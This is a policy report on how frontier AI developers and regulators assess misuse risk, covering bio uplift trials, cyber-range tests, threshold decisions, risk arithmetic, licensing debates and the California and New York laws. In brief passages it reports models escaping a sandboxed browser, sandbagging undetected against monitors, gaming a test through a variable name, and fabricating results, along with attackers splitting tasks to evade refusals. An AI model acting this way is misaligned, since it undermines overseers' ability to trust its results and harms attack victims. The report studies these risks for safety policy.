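Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one across seven companies, run by Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial measured how well people could plan on paper, but did not test whether they could carry out the work.

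### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which people did the laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each person was in.

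The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with the models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or they might have more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

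Some other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though this difference could also be due to chance. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

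The trial makes very large uplift unlikely for novices using those models on those tasks, but it does not rule out a doubling. It also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Developers have released much stronger models since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

AISI's findings suggest greater uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. This result measures writing a procedure, while the other study measured doing laboratory work, and a person with a workable procedure may still fail to carry it out. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. But AISI also says that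 novices in its studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, so the difference between writing and doing may not explain the whole disagreement.

### Tests of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to test because a laboratory can build a complete computer network for a model to attack. AISI calls such networks cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

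AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first model to finish this attack, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from May, by which time AISI had a newer version of the model and had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company) | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 |
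| The Last Ones (company) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| The Last Ones (company) | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six may be luck. The result on the industrial network is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had never finished that attack. A developer that tested only an early version could therefore have underestimated the model it released.

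The test networks also had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the attacks were easier than most real ones. AISI therefore does not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. But AISI also capped how much text each model could process in an attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker who let the model process more text might do better.

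AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both projected trends. Testers had correctly expected models to get better at cyberattacks but had underestimated how quickly.

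### The threshold decisions of 2026

Developers decide for themselves whether a model has reached one of their thresholds. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had.

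OpenAI had several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but it may have learned about some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser with strong protections, and Astra broke out of it and ran commands on the computer running it.

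*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, is more cautious. It concludes that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two companies may have chosen different targets or used "hardened" differently. If OpenAI placed the model in too high a class, it erred in the safer direction, because unnecessary safeguards do less harm than leaving people exposed.

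OpenAI put Astra in its highest class, judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and began releasing it on 3 September. OpenAI made this judgement itself and did not quantify the remaining risk in its announcement.

Astra's biology results were mixed. It scored 48% on a test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. OpenAI set the warning level for this test at 36% because about a fifth of experts score higher than that. For the Critical biology threshold, OpenAI used four tests of predicting experimental results, and Astra scored below the warning level on all of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the level was difficult to set for the three tests that used unpublished data, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit, also tested Astra. Astra's score on a test of virology knowledge was the highest SecureBio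 has recorded, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test.

A low test score can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, though OpenAI has not shown that it did this in the biology tests. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable's name.

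Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July, and later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

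The decision about Mythos 5 depended on Anthropic's definition of CB-2, which the company had recently reworded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old definition focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new definition looks harder to meet, and the decision on Mythos 5 might have been even closer under the old one.

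Outsiders can examine only the evidence that a developer publishes. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, and concluded that most of the case rested on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement and ideas inadequate. Such exercises resemble real misuse more closely than automated tests do, but they are hard for others to repeat.

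Developers also rely on comparisons with their earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance beyond the company's most capable model. Such comparisons save work, but any mistake in the earlier model's assessment carries over to the new one's.

### What a risk estimate would look like

A threshold decision says what a model can do, not how much harm people will do with it. To estimate that harm, a developer would have to combine several quantities. The extra deaths that a model causes in an average year through one kind of attack are

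Extra deaths = N × p × (u − 1) × H

N is the number of attempts a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, u is the uplift as a ratio, and H is the number of deaths in a successful attack. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Chance of success without the model (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
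| Uplift (u) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Deaths per successful attack (H) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra deaths per year | 0.002 | 3 | 4,000 |

The high estimate is two million times the low one, although none of the four inputs varies by more than a factor of 100. The four guesses are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result is about 0.07 to 120 deaths a year.

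Most of the uncertainty comes from the chance of success without the model and the number of deaths. Tests of the model reveal little about either, so better uplift trials would narrow the range only partly. Even if the developer knew the uplift exactly, the highest figure in that range would still be 1,000 times the lowest, down from somewhat under 2,000 times.

Real evidence on uplift may also leave it unclear whether a model helps or hinders attackers. Hong and colleagues estimated a range of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task, so the term (u − 1) would run from −0.26 to 1.62. At the lower end, the model would prevent deaths by giving would-be attackers bad advice.

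### Whether to use the numbers

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) still want developers to make such estimates. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, they propose that a developer first state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Ideally, the tolerance would combine probability and severity, but for now a developer could describe a scenario and limit its probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

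The developer would then decide which test scores signal danger and how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches those scores. Any two of the acceptable risk, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. Suppose the limit is one extra death a year. In the middle column of the table, the model causes three, so safeguards would have to stop at least two thirds of the attempts. If a stronger model would cause ten, they would have to stop at least 90%.

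Campos and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the risk tolerance for AI, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft failures. In 2025 they found that no AI developer had explicitly stated a risk tolerance. A company that releases a model still accepts some risk, but outsiders can't tell how much. If the company stated a number, outsiders could at least dispute it.

Campos and colleagues suggest estimating the missing quantities through structured surveys of experts, backed by measurements. For instance, experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large company.

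The Boston trial is a reason to be wary of such surveys. Beforehand, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The trial was too small to rule out the relative uplift they expected, but they badly overestimated how many novices would succeed. They were also forecasting a controlled experiment that was about to start, which should be much easier than forecasting a terrorist attack.

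Raman and colleagues raise the related objection that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear limit. They still favour thresholds, but with margins of safety and qualitative judgements to supplement the numbers. AISI's cyber results show why a margin is useful, because testing a newer version of a model or testing with a larger budget can reveal abilities that an earlier test missed. People who regard AI risk as Knightian uncertainty would go further and say that the probabilities mean very little.

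These objections are strongest when a developer uses an estimate to prove that a release is safe. A developer using the invented ranges above could not show that it met a limit of one death a year. The estimate is more useful for comparing precautions. A safeguard that stops 90% of attempts cuts the result by 90% in every column, whatever the true number of attempts, as long as the blocked attackers do not switch to another model.

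### Did developers name the right misuses?

A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 tests whether developers can foresee severe misuse. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempted intrusions succeeded.

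The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. They claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences and divided the operation into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or made up passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

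Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Its report does not name the victims or include logs that would let outsiders check the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, but not whether or how it used other models.

Developers had identified this kind of misuse in advance. In February 2025, seven months before Anthropic detected the campaign, Raman and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered cyberattacks. Anthropic had also found that its models' cyber abilities doubled in six months. Earlier in 2025, it had caught an attacker who used Claude but still directed the work closely. Anthropic says it had expected cyber abilities to keep improving, but that the speed and scale of the change stood out.

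The attackers' method was also known in outline. They hid the context of their requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in 2024 that training models to refuse is weak against this tactic. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the campaign at the start, and the company noticed it only because the activity continued. Correctly identifying the threat in advance did not prevent it, but it gave Anthropic a reason to have investigators looking for it.

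Raman and colleagues criticised the companies for frameworks that concentrate on spectacular misuse and leave out harms such as large-scale discrimination and damage to democracy. They also wanted thresholds for sexual images made without consent. The categories they found in the frameworks also did not include ordinary shootings, such as the attacks in Florida and British Columbia over which victims' families are suing OpenAI.

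These gaps mostly reflect decisions about which harms are severe enough to include. The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge, for example, would fall well below California's 50-person threshold for catastrophic risk. A developer can leave a harm out of its framework for severe risks and still have foreseen it. Researchers had measured the risk of intimate images before 2025, and it was predictable that some users would plan violence.

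A risk assessment may omit some kinds of misuse because nobody has thought of them. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new hazards without a fixed list. Their example is a model that can read very long documents. Even if the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, a user can supply it directly, so the developer has to revise its threat model. Open-ended red teaming can reduce the number of unforeseen hazards, but it cannot show that none remain.

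The espionage campaign shows that a developer can foresee a severe kind of misuse without foreseeing the specific instance. In early 2025 Anthropic could reasonably have expected spies to try using Claude for hacking, even though it could not have named the group, the 30 targets or the month. But this is only one case, and hacking was easy to predict because criminals and spies had been doing it for decades. The case does not show that developers' forecasts about biological weapons are equally good.

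## Do these industries' methods carry over to AI?

Like AI developers, makers of cars, drugs and aircraft have to assess dangers they cannot fully list, but they have some advantages that AI developers lack.

| | Cars | Drugs | Aircraft | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the assessment | The driving conditions the maker designed the car for | The medical use the maker wants approved | The flight envelope (permitted speeds, altitudes and loads) | Nothing comparable, so developers choose particular threats |
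| Can anyone measure likelihoods? | For part failures and common crashes, but not for software mistakes or hacking | For common side effects, but not for very rare ones or future abuse | For part failures, but not for crew errors or sabotage | Partly for what a model can do, but hardly at all for how often people will attempt severe misuse |
| Deliberate attackers | Engineers rate how feasible each attack is | Researchers compare the drug with known drugs of abuse, and the law restricts access | Makers build in required protections and analyse hacking separately | Testers try to get round the safeguards, since misuse is one of the main risks |
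| Who approves release | An authority in Europe, the maker itself in the US | The FDA in the US | The FAA or EASA | Usually the developer, although the US government has held back some models since June 2026 |
| Can the product be recalled? | Yes, sometimes by a software update | Yes, apart from doses people have already taken | Yes, and regulators can ground every aircraft of one type | Yes if the developer hosts the model, no if it has published the weights |

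### What the comparison supports

Makers of cars, drugs and aircraft don't have to list every misuse. They decide which misuses to look for based on how severe the harm would be and how they expect people to use the product, then rely on reports after release to find what they missed. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues against managing chatbots this way, but accepts that drugs need continued surveillance because nobody can anticipate every consequence at release.

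An incomplete list of misuses is therefore a poor reason to reject a duty to assess them. The older methods may still not work well for AI, and they have failed in their own industries too, for example with the 737 MAX and OxyContin.

AI developers can narrow their search for misuse by starting from specific severe harms, even though they cannot narrow it to specific uses. Aircraft engineers start from an effect, such as losing the brakes, and work back to what might cause it. A developer can likewise start from a successful attack on a water system and ask what the attackers would have needed and whether its model could supply it. It does not have to examine unrelated uses, such as planning a holiday. It will still miss any severe harm that nobody has thought of, so it also needs to monitor what happens after release.

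### Where AI differs

A general-purpose model is very hard to judge as a whole because it has no fixed use. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the AI industry, argues that the FDA's approach fits particular applications best. A regulator can check whether a tool for reading medical scans is safe and effective, but identifying every possible harm of the underlying model in advance may not be feasible. The institute suggests that financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide for general-purpose models. It also wants developers to document these models and their training data so that others can evaluate the applications built on them. This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe for every use, but developers can still study a few named dangers.

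AI developers also have very few severe attacks to learn from. They can't justify a limit like aviation's one in a billion, so a law requiring them to meet one would mostly lead them to invent numbers. But they could rank misuses without knowing how often each will happen, as car engineers do with malfunctions. The lack of data is also a reason to require reports, like the crash reports used in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation.

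Unlike the wall in a crash test, attackers adapt. A safeguard that stops every known attack may fail a week later when somebody publishes a new one. A single approval before release is therefore less useful for AI than for a car's bumper. Car cybersecurity rules already address this problem by requiring manufacturers to monitor for new attacks and report on them every year.

A model's abilities can also change after its release. If someone connects it to new software tools or lets it work for longer, it may complete attacks that it failed in testing. A tablet's chemistry, by contrast, stays the same after approval, even if doctors find new uses for it. Developers can partly address this by testing models with the tools they expect people to add and repeating the tests after major changes. They can't be expected to test every tool other companies might build, so this difference somewhat narrows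 the duty to anticipate misuse.

A deeper objection is that nobody understands how these models work well enough to interpret the tests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that a safety test is useful only if a theory connects its result to situations that nobody tested. For car crashes, their simplified example is Newton's second law:

F = m × a

The force on a car in a crash equals its mass times how sharply it slows down. A slower crash produces less force, so a car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should also protect them at 40 km/h. Drug researchers also use theories, such as those about how body weight affects the right dose. No such theory exists for language models, which learn whatever patterns in their training data help them predict text.

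Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word. If a child then asked how to build a bomb without using the word, the toy might explain. Mathematical proof is not a practical alternative, because even proving that a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

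The older industries' theories are incomplete. In the 1990s, some airbags that protected adults in fast crashes killed children in slow ones. Drug trials can detect harm that nobody can explain, as long as the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug. AI testers can't count on their prompts resembling the ones people will later use, because attackers will look for wording that the testers missed.

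A good test result is therefore weak evidence that a model's safeguards will hold, but a bad result is much stronger evidence that the model is dangerous. A model that takes over a test network can carry out that attack, whether or not anyone understands how. The lack of a theory is a reason not to certify models as safe, but developers can still be required to test for dangerous abilities. Stanovsky and colleagues propose that humans approve what AI does in high-risk uses. This might prevent mistakes in a hospital, but it would do little against misuse, because the human giving approval is the attacker.

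These industries' methods carry over least well to AI models whose weights are published. Makers of cars, drugs and aircraft can leave some dangers undiscovered at release partly because they can learn about them later and act. A developer that has published a model's weights can still collect reports from outsiders, but it can no longer withdraw the model. A duty to monitor or recall these models therefore achieves little, and assessment before release matters more. That assessment is also less reliable than the equivalent for cars, because an AI test can't show that a dangerous ability is absent. Anyone who publishes the weights of a very capable model accepts a risk that they may be unable to reduce later.

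### Techniques worth borrowing

In an early survey, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked at methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They chose ten techniques and rated how strongly companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should consider each one.

| Rating | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Lists of risk types, the Delphi technique, risk matrices |
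| Recommended | Future scenarios, the fishbone method (working back from a risk to its causes), causal maps, bow tie analysis |
| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis (how one event changes the odds of another), system-theoretic process analysis (how controls can fail), checklists |

Bow tie analysis is one method that might apply to misuse. An analyst draws an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then marks the safeguards along each route. The event might be a criminal using a model to break into a water company's network. He might get the model's help with a cover story or a stolen account, which the developer could guard against with filters and account checks. Once inside, he might demand a ransom or tamper with the supply, and the developer could limit the damage by warning the company quickly. The analyst can see from the diagram which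 routes have no safeguard, without having to estimate probabilities.

A risk matrix is a grid that usually combines an event's severity with its likelihood. Another version uses vulnerability instead of likelihood, which suits AI better when nobody knows how often attackers will try. Developers' capability thresholds also leave out the number of attempts.

In the Delphi technique, experts make forecasts anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. This stops one confident person from dominating the discussion, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. The forecasters who badly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Boston laboratory trial might have made the same mistake after several rounds of Delphi.

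Koessler and Schuett left out techniques designed for hardware reliability. They also doubted that fault trees, a main tool of aircraft safety, could on their own reveal much about AI catastrophes, because such catastrophes would involve interactions among technical, economic and political events. They thought that the techniques they chose "will not be sufficient" and that companies must also test their models for dangerous capabilities. Their ratings of how well each method fits AI are based on judgement rather than trials at AI companies.

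They also cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training one. The group was small and doesn't represent everyone in the field, but its members evidently did not think assessing these risks was impossible.

Later work has borrowed more than individual techniques. Campos and colleagues, for example, took up the idea of a risk tolerance. Choosing the tolerance is partly political, because an engineer can estimate how many deaths a model might cause but cannot determine from engineering alone how many the public should accept. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones and works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify. Risk regulation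 also tends to assume that people will use a technology and that the task is to fix it.

### Should governments license models like drugs?

The most ambitious proposal is to make developers obtain government approval before release, as drug makers do. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared AI models with the medical devices that the FDA considers riskiest. They proposed similar oversight for the most capable AI models:

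- Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs.
- Outside auditors would examine each model, and the regulator would have to approve it before release.
- Some high-risk applications would need a second approval.
- Developers and companies using the model would disclose incidents, including near misses, and would have to restrict a model that proved harmful.

Stein and Dunlop admitted that the cost of compliance could favour large companies and that the FDA's methods might miss unexpected abilities. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI*, calls for "earnest consideration" of approval but recommends several steps for governments to take before applying it to frontier models.

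Critics worry most about delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays with such drugs. Regulators may be too cautious because they get blamed for approving harmful products but rarely for holding back useful ones. The article also notes that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model often stays in use for only 10 to 15 months.

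That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the years of drug development include discovery and trials as well as the FDA's review. But the review alone would be long for an AI model. The FDA usually aims to review an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. If a model stays current for a year, a review of that length would take up five sixths of that time, while a 30-day review would take up about a twelfth. A licensing scheme could be fast enough to be useful, but only if it required far less than the FDA does.

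Out of Control also argues that licensing would favour big companies with lawyers and compliance teams. A law could reduce this problem by covering only the largest developers, though university laboratories and start-ups might still struggle if they grew. The paper's constitutional objection is that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech could be a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before publication. If courts accepted this argument, it would threaten approval requirements much more directly than it would a duty to run tests.

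The regulator would also need experts, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. Regulators who depend on a company's knowledge may come to share its view of the risks, a problem known as regulatory capture. The FAA's reliance on Boeing employees shows that even a long-established regulator can have this problem.

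A licence might also give people false confidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which published Stein and Dunlop's proposal, has separately found that evaluations alone are not enough to determine whether products built on these models are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. If the government approved a model based on such tests, its customers might reasonably trust the approval more than the tests justified. OxyContin's first label, which the FDA had approved, gave doctors similar false reassurance about abuse.

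These objections are serious, but they are mostly about approval. American car makers need no approval but still have to report defects and crashes. AI developers could have similar duties without a licensing system. Some of the same problems would remain, because an auditor can also miss a danger or become too close to a company.

### Informal licensing in 2026

The US government began to control some releases in 2026 without a licensing law. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". After opposition from the industry and within the White House, President Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. According to a commentary in Just Security, he could not lawfully have required licences unless an existing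 statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. According to an *Economist* editorial republished by Mint, the restriction on Fable applied only to non-Americans, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by withdrawing the model for everyone. The department lifted the ban on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic adjusted the model's safety protections. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme enforced this way is voluntary only in name. But Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser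 Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Fable's withdrawal and return show that a developer can recall a hosted model quickly. But while drug makers know roughly what evidence the FDA expects, AI companies had no comparable guidance. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The White House finished a testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage of models as an unknown. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use such secret powers to punish one company and help another. Published criteria and a right to go to court would address much of this criticism and still let the government stop a dangerous release.

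Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relying on anonymous sources quoted by Axios, reports that the framework exempts open-source models. If so, the government's review leaves out the models that developers can't withdraw after release. But the *Economist* editorial says China's best models are only months behind America's and that most have published weights, so permanently blocking an American model would not keep its abilities from criminals for long. It might give hospitals and water companies a few months to repair their systems.

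Members of Congress disagree about whether a developer should need permission to release a model or the government should need a reason to block its release. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require approval before certain advanced models could be deployed (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a charter system in which high-risk models would have to pass safety tests in government facilities (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

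Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would instead let a developer release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This would cause much less delay than drug-style approval, but to prove the danger, the government would often need evidence that only the developer has. The draft's requirements for testing and outside review would help only if they gave officials that evidence before the release.

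Six companies agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Both parties in Congress support bills that would make risk frameworks compulsory, but Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

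## Which risks do AI laws require developers to assess?

California and the EU already require AI developers to assess severe risks, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will. Congress has not passed such a requirement. None of the state or EU laws requires a developer to foresee every misuse. The three states define a short list of disasters that large developers must address. The EU names four severe risks and also requires developers to look for others.

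### California's definition

Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size, in which the model acts in one of three ways. Each part of the definition excludes some risks.

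| Part of the definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material" risk | Dangers nobody could reasonably expect, and dangers too slight to matter |
| "Materially contribute" | Disasters in which the model played a trivial part |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion | Smaller harms, and falls in share prices |
| "A single incident" | Many small harms that add up to a large one |
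| Three named routes to harm | Everything else a model might do |

If a model helped with ten separate poisonings that each killed 20 people, 200 people would die but no single incident would reach the threshold. The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so developers have to judge how unlikely a disaster must be before they can ignore it.

The duty is further limited to harm that could arise in one of three ways. The model could provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it could evade the control of its developer or user. It could also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

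Only the weapons part of SB 53's definition plainly describes a person misusing a model. The definition would also cover a criminal who tells a model to attack a company and then leaves it to work unsupervised, but probably not one who supervises the attack. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude would probably fall outside the definition, even if it had done $1 billion of damage, because people directed it. This gap may matter little in practice, because testing whether a model can attack a network alone also shows a lot about how it could help a hacker. But a developer that ignored supervised hacking could reasonably argue that SB 53 did not cover it.

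Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the casualty threshold and arises through one of the three routes. A model that gave expert help with a weapon that could hurt only ten people would not qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* makes the definition look broader than it is, because it lists the threshold and the routes as if any one of them were enough.

SB 53's most important exclusion covers information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answer. The exclusion is also limited to information. If a model works out why a particular experiment failed, the developer would struggle to show that a textbook offered the same help. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with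 other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no open-ended item in its list of harms. California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law covers the right models and developers, but this review does not include the list of harms, so the legislature would have to add any new harm.

### The framework and the transparency report

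A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, decisions about whether to release a model, outside testing and the security of unreleased model weights.

SB 53 requires a company to test a model before release only indirectly. The company must describe how it assesses its models, do what it has described and publish a summary of the results. The law does not set the thresholds, specify the tests or limit the risk a company may accept.

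A company could therefore write an undemanding framework and easily comply with it. Publication discourages this to some extent, since customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. This rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a reasonable, honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not a violation.

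SB 53 also lets companies revise their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It would allow a change like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for new biological weapons, if the company explained it in time.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part, if at all. Companies can put all this in the system cards they already publish. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

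### How New York weakened its law

New York's legislature initially passed a stricter bill than California's. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that an industry group, the AI Alliance Association, made the common objection that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products, and predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York.

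New York's 2025 RAISE bill required more of developers than SB 53 does, but it did not require them to foresee every harm. Its threshold for harm was death or injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in damages, according to the security association ASIS International. The bill also banned risky releases (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act*, 2025) and set rules on test records (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). An amendment published by the New York State Senate (2026) replaced it.

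| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as finally signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Release | Prohibited if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition |
| Safeguards | Whatever is appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Records of tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries |

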